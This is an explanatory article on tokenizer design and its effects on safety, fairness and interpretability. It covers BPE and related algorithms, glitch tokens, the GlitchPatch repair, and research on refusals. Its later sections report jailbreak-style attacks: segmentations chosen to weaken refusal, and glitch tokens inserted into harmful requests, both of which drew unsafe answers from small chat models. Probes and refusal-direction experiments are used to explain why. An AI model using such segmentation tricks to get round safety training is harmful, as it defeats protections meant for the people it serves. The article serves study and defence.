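# How Tokenizer Design Affects the Safety, Fairness and Interpretability of Language Models

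## How a tokenizer is built and which choices it fixes

A language model predicts how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into numbers and the model's output back into text. The tokenizer's vocabulary is a fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, each with its own number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. The model receives a sequence of token numbers, predicts the next number, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

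Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) shows how the tokenizer for SmolLM3-3B, a small model, converts "Hello world" into two numbers, 9906 and 1917. The second token includes the space, so " world" and "world" are different vocabulary entries. The guide divides tokenization into four stages. A normaliser cleans up the text, for example by lowercasing it, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into rough chunks, the main algorithm turns the chunks into vocabulary entries, and a last step adds any reserved markers the model requires. A decoder converts the tokens back into text.

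Developers first build the tokenizer by counting strings in a sample of text. They then freeze it and train the model on text the tokenizer has split. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) write in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that before a model sees data, "its tokenizer has already determined how the data appears."

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addresses a problem with translation systems whose vocabularies held 30,000 to 50,000 whole words. These systems could not process or produce a word outside their vocabulary, and German forms new compounds all the time. Using single letters would solve that problem but make every text several times longer, which takes more computation and puts related words far apart. The paper instead keeps frequent words whole and builds rare ones from smaller parts. To find the parts, it adapts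 byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994, and most language models still use the adapted version.

### Byte-pair encoding on five words

Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in its online course, uses a corpus of five words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. BPE starts with single characters, so the first vocabulary has seven entries: b, g, h, n, p, s and u. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, weighting each word by its frequency. The pair u+g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so its count is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. No other pair is as frequent, so BPE adds "ug" as the eighth entry, replaces u+g with "ug" throughout the corpus, and counts the pairs again.

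| Pair | At the start | After merge 1 (ug) | After merge 2 (un) | After merge 3 (hug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u+g | **20** | – | – | – |
| p+u | 17 | 12 | – | – |
| u+n | 16 | **16** | – | – |
| h+u | 15 | – | – | – |
| g+s | 5 | – | – | – |
| b+u | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| h+ug | – | 15 | **15** | – |
| p+ug | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ug+s | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| p+un | – | – | 12 | **12** |
| b+un | – | – | 4 | 4 |
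| hug+s | – | – | – | 5 |

The first four merges are therefore "ug", "un", "hug" and "pun". The vocabulary now has 11 entries, the seven characters plus one for each merge. A real tokenizer runs the same loop tens or hundreds of thousands of times, and the number of merges is the only setting BPE itself needs.

The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug", which was not in the corpus, starts as b, u, g. The first rule joins u and g, but no rule joins b to "ug", so the result is b|ug. "Unhug" becomes un|hug, roughly as a person would split it. But "bun", which *was* in the corpus, stays in two pieces, b|un, because it occurred only four times. Whether a word stays whole depends on frequency in the corpus, not on meaning or grammar.

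The procedure is also greedy. The pair p+u began in second place with 17 occurrences and fell to 12 because the first merge had used up the u in "pug". In a real vocabulary, this can split words oddly. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, splits "Thing" as T|hing, although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary. BPE never deletes an entry. Sennrich and colleagues found "safeguar" among their symbols, although it no longer occurred in their training text once it had been merged into "safeguard".

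### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece also merges pairs but ranks them differently. It divides the count of the pair by the product of the counts of its two parts, a rule that *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) writes as

$$\text{score}(a,b)=\frac{\text{freq}(ab)}{\text{freq}(a)\cdot\text{freq}(b)}.$$

WordPiece's score favours pairs whose parts rarely occur apart. On the five-word corpus, this changes the first merge. The letter u occurs 36 times, and every pair that contains it scores 1/36, or about 0.028. The letter g occurs 20 times and s occurs 5 times, always after g, so the pair g+s scores 5/(20 × 5) = 0.05 and WordPiece merges "gs" first. According to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021), WordPiece ignores the order of merges when it splits text and takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits, working from left to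 right.

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduces Unigram, which removes pieces from a large vocabulary instead of adding them to a small one as BPE does. It starts with far too many pieces, such as all characters plus the most frequent substrings, and gives each a probability. The probability of a segmentation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The algorithm estimates how much worse the vocabulary would fit the corpus without each piece, keeps the most useful pieces (about 80 percent), re-estimates the probabilities, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It never removes single characters. Given a text, Unigram picks the most probable segmentation, and it can also supply other likely segmentations, which plain BPE cannot. In Kudo's translation tests, the two methods scored about the same when each used only its best segmentation.

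(The name SentencePiece turns up often in this connection. It is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram, so the name alone leaves the algorithm open.)

### Characters and bytes

The toy tokenizer cannot represent the "m" in "mug" because its corpus had no m, so it can only emit a placeholder for "unknown". The usual fix is to start from bytes.

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character of nearly every script, and UTF-8 is the common rule for writing that number in bytes. An English letter takes one byte. A character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three: न is stored as 224, 164, 168. A byte-level BPE tokenizer includes all 256 byte values in its starting vocabulary, so it can encode any text. But Hindi starts the merging process with three symbols per character where English has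 one, so the tokenizer uses some merges just to put characters back together. *Between words and characters* argues that bytes are another fixed tokenization scheme, which a standards body designed with other aims in mind, rather than a neutral base.

### What the designer decides

Choosing between BPE and its alternatives is one of several decisions in building a tokenizer. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) argues that the other decisions deserve as much care as the model's architecture. Most of them come before any merging starts.

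- The training corpus determines which strings are frequent enough for an entry of their own. It trades one kind of text against another, since an entry spent on English web prose is not available for Tamil or for computer code. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give two examples: a corpus full of the typo "teh" may produce a token for it, and the tokenizer of Google's T5 model has no way to represent curly brackets, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.
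- Vocabulary size trades shorter sequences against a larger model.
- Pre-tokenization rules cut the text at spaces and punctuation first, and ordinary BPE cannot merge across those cuts. They trade compression for tidy units that the model can reuse: "New York" can never be one token, however often it occurs. Details differ between models, so GPT-2's rules force "we'll" apart into we|'ll while those of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, let it stay whole.
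- The treatment of digits and spaces trades length against regularity. GPT-4's rules cut "1337" into 133|7, other tokenizers give every digit its own token, and the consequences for arithmetic come later. Runs of spaces raise the same problem in code, where indentation carries meaning.
- Text normalisation merges variants of the same string, such as "coöperate" and "cooperate", at the price of a distinction that the model can then never recover.
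- Fallback to bytes guarantees that no input is unreadable, in exchange for 256 entries and long sequences wherever a script is rare in the corpus.
- Reserved control tokens, which mark such things as the start of a user's message, give the model a clear view of structure but also something for an attacker to imitate.

Some of these rules are now in dispute. SuperBPE, a recent variant, drops the ban on merging across spaces once the vocabulary reaches a set size, so frequent phrases can become single tokens. But removing pre-tokenization entirely seems to be a mistake, since Alqahtani and colleagues report that it consistently lowers performance in the studies they review.

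### From token number to vector

A token's number only identifies its row in a table, so token 1917 is no more closely related to token 1918 than to any other. The table has one row for each vocabulary entry, and each row is a vector of *d* numbers called an embedding. When the model reads a token, it looks up that token's embedding and does all further computation on that vector. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model. The model can therefore learn about a token's input embedding from the training text only when that token occurs in it.

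The way a tokenizer splits a word determines what the model can share between words. If "dogs" is split into dog|s, the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" and has to work out the plural from the second token. Altıntaş and colleagues note that if "dogs" is a single token, one vector has to represent both the animal and the plural.

A second table of the same shape at the model's output turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. With *V* entries and vectors of length *d*, the two tables hold 2 × *V* × *d* numbers. Some models use a single table for both input and output, which halves this number.

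Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026), in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, measured the trade-off between shorter sequences and larger vocabulary tables. They trained BPE tokenizers of different sizes on 500 megabytes of English educational web text and paired each with the same small model, with *d* = 512 and 37.7 million parameters in its body. Increasing the vocabulary 32-fold, from 8,192 to 262,144 entries, raised the average token length from 4.00 to 5.19 characters and made sequences about 23 percent shorter. It also raised the model's total parameters from 47.3 million to 307.3 million, with nearly nine tenths of the larger model in its two vocabulary tables. Doubling the vocabulary again increased characters per token by only 0.6 percent.

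Later merges save fewer tokens because BPE merges the most frequent pair first, and a merge saves one token each time its pair occurs. In the toy corpus, the five words take 113 symbols in all when spelled out in characters. The four merges save 20, 16, 15 and 12 symbols, which leaves 50. Every new entry adds the same two rows of *d* numbers, however many tokens it saves.

The overhead of a large vocabulary matters much less in large models, because the rest of the model grows faster than the embedding tables. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, call this overhead negligible in models above 100 billion parameters. Vocabularies have grown accordingly, from 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 to 200,019 in OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 250,000 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026).

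*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) observes that developers usually choose the vocabulary size with little rationale. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more deliberate choice. A published scaling rule suggested about 132,500 entries, but the developers chose 163,840 because they planned to train on 10 trillion tokens. They went no higher because a very large vocabulary slows the model down in use. Even a careful choice rests on guesses about how people will use the model, because developers normally settle the vocabulary before anyone plans the serving. In Mittal and colleagues' measurements, the most efficient vocabulary had about 32,000 entries when the model served one request at a time and about 524,000 when it served 64 together.

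### Why the vocabulary is hard to change later

If a developer swaps in a new tokenizer after training, number 1917 stands for some other string, but row 1917 still holds the vector for " world", and every later layer has adapted to the old vectors and the old way of splitting text. The developer can copy the rows for strings that both vocabularies contain. For a new string, a common starting point is the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites evidence that replacing or heavily altering a tokenizer requires extensive further training to keep the model from getting worse, and that larger additions require longer training.

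A trained model's vocabulary can be replaced, at least in small models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes replacing the 151,000-entry vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with a Portuguese one of 49,000 entries. This removed about 68 percent of the embedding parameters without any retraining. The models kept much of their ability on the harder set of tests, but their scores fell on the easier set, which depends more on plain text prediction.

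Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of building their own. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged, and the Pythia models use the one from the earlier GPT-NeoX-20B. Decisions that one team made for one corpus therefore also affect models that other teams train on different data.

### One text, many segmentations

After its four merges the toy tokenizer always encodes "hug" as the single token hug. The vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, so two other sequences spell the same word:

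- hug
- h|ug
- h|u|g

The first is the canonical segmentation, the one the tokenizer produces. The other two are non-canonical, meaning they decode to the same text but the tokenizer never produces them. Vieira and colleagues define this precisely using a function τ that encodes text as tokens and a function κ that decodes tokens to text. Decoding an encoded text always returns the original text, so κ(τ(*s*)) = *s*. But encoding a decoded token sequence doesn't always return the original tokens, and a sequence *t* is canonical only if it does, that is, if τ(κ(*t*)) = *t*.

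The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text because the choices multiply. The string "hug" has three segmentations. In "hughug", each half can take any of the three independently, giving 3 × 3 = 9, and ten repetitions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Real vocabularies offer many more pieces. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary (the canonical one is Tok|ens) and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract.

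A reader sees the same text in all of these, but the model receives a different input for each, with different numbers and vectors. In an example of Kudo's, "Hello world" is 13586, 137, 255 when the cut falls after "Hell" and 320, 7363, 255 when it falls after "H". Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that ordinary training shows a model only canonical sequences. Some developers, however, mix in random cuts so that the model learns how words are composed.

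The model can still produce non-canonical sequences, because it gives every token some probability at every step. Geh and colleagues found that for short, common strings, nearly all the probability was on the canonical tokenization. For rare words, a non-canonical tokenization can be more likely. The canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" is Hyp|nop|atu|rist, but the model gave it a probability of 0.0004, compared with 0.9948 for Hyp|no|patu|rist.

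These choices might matter for safety because safety training mostly covers ordinary text in its canonical form, and covers rare entries, unusual splits and imitated control tokens less well. They might matter for fairness because, with a vocabulary built mainly from English, the same message takes more tokens in other languages. They might matter for interpretability because researchers record a model's internal activity token by token, so a word that one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into four can look like two different things inside the model.

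## Vocabulary entries that the model barely learned

Developers often build the tokenizer from one corpus and train the model on another. The two can differ a lot, for instance if the developer filters the training text more strictly after freezing the tokenizer. A string that was common in the first corpus can then have its own vocabulary entry but rarely appear in the second. Such entries are called under-trained tokens.

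Because the token so rarely occurs, its row in the input table stays close to its random starting values. The output table behaves differently. In plain gradient descent, each prediction during training changes the output row $u_v$ of every entry $v$ by

$$\Delta u_v = -\eta\,(p_v - y_v)\,h.$$

Here *h* is the model's final vector, $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to *v* as the next token, $y_v$ is 1 if *v* came next and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. For a token that never occurs, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step subtracts a small multiple of *h* from the token's output row. The model learns not to produce the token but learns nothing about its meaning. All absent tokens receive similar updates, so their output rows come to resemble one another.

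BPE itself also causes under-training. A leftover piece such as "safeguar" can be frequent in both corpora and still almost never reach the model, because the tokenizer merges it into the longer entry "safeguard".

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how researchers first came across such tokens by accident while studying how GPT models arrange their token embeddings. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they were unrelated to the clusters. Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

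When the two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model gave evasive answers, spelled out unrelated words or produced insults. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary and passed the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374, of which they judged about 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so produced the odder behaviour, and people now call such entries glitch tokens. By mid-February 2023 ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, although the GPT-3 models still had the problem.

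Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the names to members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The developer Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one member, davidjl123, posted there 163,477 times. These names were probably frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, and OpenAI probably later filtered out comments with so little content, though this is inferred from the strings. One reader found the same names in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, which could also have been the source.

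The vocabulary also keeps intermediate strings from merging. BPE numbers entries in the order it creates them. " TheNitrome" is entry 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, so the shorter string probably became obsolete one merge after BPE created it.

### Finding such entries from the weights

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a procedure for finding these entries, which had first been discovered by accident. Entries that training hardly changed can be recognised in the model's embedding tables by unusually short input vectors, in some models, or by output rows that resemble those of entries known to be unused. Land and Bartolo use these signs to list candidates, then prompt the model to repeat each one and count it as under-trained only if the model fails. Typically, between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary was under-trained by this test.

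Land and Bartolo traced some of the under-trained entries they confirmed in StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to single documents. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one very repetitive file can add an entry to the vocabulary.

A published vocabulary is therefore a partial record of the tokenizer's corpus, even if the developer keeps that corpus secret. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", apparently from the software behind a shopping site, and several strings from video games. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) applies the same idea to newer OpenAI models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the tokenizer of this open-weight model extends GPT-4o's. Finke reports that GPT-5 shares the gpt-oss vocabulary, so researchers can use the open model's embeddings to look for odd entries in GPT-5's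 vocabulary. Many of those entries are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

A string's presence in the vocabulary only shows that it was in the tokenizer's corpus. To test whether such strings were also in the model's training data, Finke asked GPT-5 and several related models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens, four times each. A model can't learn the meaning of a token that is absent from its training data, so a reliably correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred there. GPT-5 translated some tokens correctly all four times and others never. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), which is consistent with GitHub being the source, but also with the strings being common across the web. One reader of Finke's post objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding, which Finke used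 to choose the tokens. This objection applies more to the choice of tokens than to the translation results.

### Three reports about recent models

Finke also asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token. GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word meaning "people". The model had evidently learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it, so this is a glitch token that was not wholly untrained.

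*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites Finke's post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. It also cites reports about Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, which are much weaker evidence.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that when a user sends Claude "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else, Claude often writes the missing text itself, as if the user's message were unfinished. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) measured a closely related effect over more than 1,300 calls. A message of three hyphens, which marks a dividing line in the formatting language Markdown, made the model write whole stories and reports in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. Other Markdown markers had the same effect, but two hyphens and the HTML tag for a dividing line did not. Adding one line of instructions saying that the model was chatting with a user reduced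 the count to 0 of 24. The fault seems to lie in how the model judges where the user's turn ends, because a badly learned vector for one entry would not explain why several markers trigger the effect or why a sentence elsewhere in the prompt stops it.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's forum whose title mentions an infinite repetition loop. A loop alone is no evidence of a glitch token, though, because loops also occur on ordinary words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing "are" about a thousand times in a row, and the reply calls this a known issue also seen on other models.

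### How many entries fail

Tang and colleagues tested ten open models on every entry in their vocabularies. They asked each model to repeat the entry, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They classified an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, 17.17 percent of entries in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86 percent in Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

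These figures are many times higher than Land and Bartolo's, largely because the definition is so broad. Counting letters is hard for language models even in common words, and about 22 percent of the entries that failed did so only on the counting test. An appendix to the paper gives the numbers under stricter definitions:

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails any test | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails to repeat |
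|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 (17.2%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 11,733 (9.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 (12.4%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 10,049 (7.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 (18.4%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 23,464 (9.0%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 21,740 (8.3%) |

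Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by arguing that a general weakness at counting can't explain all the failures, since at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes. But the table suggests that model ability explains a good part of them. The two Llama models share a tokenizer, and the larger one fails on 28 percent fewer entries. On repetition alone, it fails on 14 percent fewer. For the two Gemma models, the figures are 25 and 7 percent. Failure to repeat a string depends less on model size, as one would expect if the vocabulary and the training text cause it.

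Even the repetition figures probably overstate how many entries are under-trained. The test requires an exact match, so a model that completed "bsite" to "website" would fail, although it has clearly learned the fragment. Land and Bartolo also required evidence from the weights.

### Repairing a model that is already trained

Tang and colleagues tried to repair two models by deleting the merge rules that create barely learned entries, so that the tokenizer would leave those strings in smaller pieces that the models had learned better. This made both models worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails on it.

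In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rules fixed 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens and broke 9.73 percent of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, this fixed about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, raising the overall failure rate from 17.17 to 18.91 percent. Splitting the strings further broke more normal tokens and did not reliably fix more glitch tokens.

GlitchPatch doesn't change the merge rules. The tokenizer processes the text as usual, and a lookup table then replaces the number of each known glitch token with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because that token's number isn't in the table. The method relies on the model handling segmentations its tokenizer would never produce, which models can often do.

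Most of the work goes into filling the table. For each glitch token, the method looks for alternative sequences made only of entries that passed all three tests, with at most eight extra tokens. A quick estimate picks out the eight most promising candidates, and the model then tries each of them in 12 prompts. With the default settings, a candidate's score is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

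where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failing prompts that now succeed, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of working prompts that now fail, $m_+$ the number that worked originally, and Δ the number of extra tokens. Suppose a glitch token originally succeeds on 6 of the 12 prompts. A replacement with two extra tokens that fixes five prompts and breaks none scores 0.41. If it also breaks one, the score drops to 0.08, barely above the threshold of 0.05. A candidate must also pass three separate checks, and the winner has to succeed on four new prompts before it enters the table.

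Tang and colleagues compared this with three earlier repairs, all of which intervene inside the model. The figures are averages over the ten models, and the preparation times are for eight A100 processors.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity while the model runs | 24.63% | 2.19 hours |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of the affected tokens | 58.39% | 4.28 hours |
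| GlitchCleaner | A small trained add-on to the model | 70.73% | 10.41 hours |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 0.89 hours |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of failing entries from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. The result holds under the stricter definitions. GlitchPatch fixed 82.24 percent of the entries that failed the repetition test, and the four methods ranked in the same order. It broke no normal entries because its design leaves them unchanged. The earlier methods also broke very few, under 0.05 percent on average.

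The final test used reworded versions of the same three kinds of task as the search, so it may overstate how well the method works. Results were more modest on other tasks containing glitch tokens. Average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent on answering questions about named entities, copying whole sentences and completing code.

### What harm the evidence supports

The best-documented harm is that models get names wrong. Willison noted that GPT-4 read the username " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" described a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome" it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 glitch tokens per model in the three everyday tasks, and the unrepaired models failed at least one task on 70.7 percent of the tokens. A wrong name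 in a database query or a program can be damaging, and it's easy to overlook because the rest of the output looks normal.

Such strings are rare in ordinary use, though. Even under the broad definition, only 1.9 percent of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token. The share was 7.6 percent in the programming benchmark. GlitchPatch replaced text in 489 questions, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

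The evidence on safety is thinner. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent on average. After the repair, this fell to 6.1 percent. The text of the requests was the same both times, so the change in token numbers accounts for the difference. But they report no result for the same requests without an inserted string, so it is unclear how much a glitch token increases the chance of an unsafe answer. It is also still conjecture that an error on one string could spread through a chain of automated tools and cause a serious failure.

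### Prevention before training

Preventing under-trained tokens takes less work than repairing them. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that matches the model's training data, to process both in the same way, and to look for under-trained entries before a full training run. A developer can also run the finished tokenizer over the training text and count how often each entry occurs. This catches leftovers like " TheNitrome" and strings that the filters removed. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary.

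Some bad entries are hard to avoid with ordinary BPE, because it needs a piece like "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Teams that reuse a tokenizer also inherit its mistakes. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the tokens closest to the average embedding in GPT-J too.

For these models, the only alternative to replacing the vocabulary is a repair afterwards. GlitchPatch's table fits only one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after every round of further training. The table also can't help with a glitch token when no other tokens in the vocabulary can spell the same string, which was the case for 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

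## Why a refusal can depend on how the request is segmented

GlitchPatch works because models can usually read a word even when it is split into pieces that their tokenizer would never produce. But safety-trained models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the same text is segmented in an unusual way. They still understand the request in these cases, so a lack of comprehension can't explain the missing refusals.

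### How well models read unusual segmentations

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, from school science questions to arithmetic. They gave each model the same questions in the canonical segmentation, in a random finer one, and character by character. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model kept.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
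|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had not met such sequences in training, so these are high figures, at least for Qwen. The averages hide large differences, though. With random segmentation, Qwen lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, while OLMo fell from 85.4 to 48.4 percent on easy science questions. Finer segmentations generally did more damage. (On a few tasks that depend on single letters or digits, the unusual segmentation helped, as a later section explains.)

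A small model can lose more accuracy from a change in segmentation after narrow training. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on word games, such as picking the word with the most b's. It answered 94.0 percent correctly with the canonical segmentation and 64.2 percent with random ones. Accuracy dropped to 6.1 percent with segmentations chosen to mislead it, so a model's average performance on random segmentations is a poor guide to its worst case.

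Models acquire part of their ability to read unusual segmentations during pretraining. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that models become partly insensitive to segmentation as they train, although they see only canonically tokenized text. This is probably because such text already contains many word fragments. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into diction|aries, so a model has to learn something about spelling to connect the two. The early layers then combine the pieces of a word into one representation, a process called detokenization.

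Pretraining alone doesn't produce sensible answers, however. When Zheng and colleagues gave a pretrained model a request for a recipe character by character, its reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of requests and answers, largely fixes this. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues repeated this training on a small Llama model, changing one part of it at a time. The template that separates the request from the answer was essential. Without it, the share of output words found on a list of common English words fell from 0.786 to 0.070.

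One explanation is that models treat an unusual segmentation as bad spelling. A pretrained model would then continue in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. The instruction-tuned version correctly repeated 92.0 percent of the re-segmented words. But when it had to choose between a re-segmented word and a real misspelling, it identified the misspelling only 55.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

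### What happens to the refusal

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied the effect inside OLMo-2-7B. They began with the pretrained model and 20 harmless sentences. They tried all 526 possible ways to split a single token in these sentences and measured how each split changed the probability of an expected continuation. The effect varied widely. The median split lowered the probability by about 10 percent, and 39.2 percent of splits raised it, but splitting "river" into riv|er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

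They then tested the chat version on 200 harmful requests. None produced an unsafe answer in canonical form, but 40.0 percent did with segmentations chosen to weaken refusal. The true figure is probably lower, because the automated judge that decided which answers were unsafe had overcounted them in an earlier round of tests. A human annotator checked a sample of 56 answers that the judge had called unsafe in that round and found that only 39 complied with a harmful request.

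To see what had changed inside the model, Wolf and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. At each layer, the model holds a vector *h* for every token, and the probe computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The weights *w* and the offset *b* come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. If such a weighted sum can separate harmful from benign requests, the model's activity contains the distinction in a form that later computation could easily use.

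Wolf and colleagues fitted a refusal probe on canonical prompts, using the vector at the last token before the answer. Earlier research had found that activity at this position reflects whether the model will refuse. They fitted a second probe to sort harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud and malware. They then froze both probes and applied them to 63 held-out harmful requests.

| Segmentation | Classified as harmful | Topic correct |
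|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, with equally many added tokens | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Chosen to weaken refusal | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Always guessing the largest topic would score 0.35, so the topic remains readable in all three cases. Random segmentation damages both signals. The chosen segmentations damage the refusal signal so much further that the probe labels 43 of the 63 harmful requests as benign. They don't damage the topic signal any more than random segmentation does.

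A probe only shows that information is present in the activity, which leaves open whether the model uses it. Wolf and colleagues therefore also intervened in the model directly. They averaged the vectors at layer 16 for harmful prompts and for benign prompts, and took the difference:

$$r=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{benign}}.$$

Researchers call this vector a refusal direction because adding it to a model's activity makes refusal more likely. Wolf and colleagues added it while the model answered the 80 re-segmented requests that had led to unsafe answers. The model refused 63 of them and answered 4 unsafely. A random vector of the same length produced no refusals and left 74 answers unsafe. The mechanism that produces refusals is therefore still intact, but the unusual segmentation does not activate it. Adding the vector is not a useful defence because it also made the model refuse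 55 percent of benign prompts.

Wolf and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, a term from earlier research for cases where a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs but its safety training doesn't. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text, including many word fragments, than safety training, which covers far fewer requests, nearly always in canonical form. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't vary the amount of safety training, which would test it more directly.

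OLMo-2-7B was also the weakest of the three models in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so its refusals might be unusually fragile. But Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B also gave unsafe answers, to 32.0 and 38.5 percent of the requests respectively, when the segmentations were deliberately chosen. OLMo, Llama and Gemma are all small models here, and Wolf and colleagues ran the probes only on OLMo.

Testing refusals on ordinary text doesn't reveal which ones are fragile. In the earlier round of tests, how firmly OLMo refused a request in canonical form did not predict whether re-segmenting the request would break the refusal. The prediction score was 0.485, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

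### Training on random segmentations

One way to fix this is to train the model on many segmentations of each text. Researchers have proposed several methods for sampling them.

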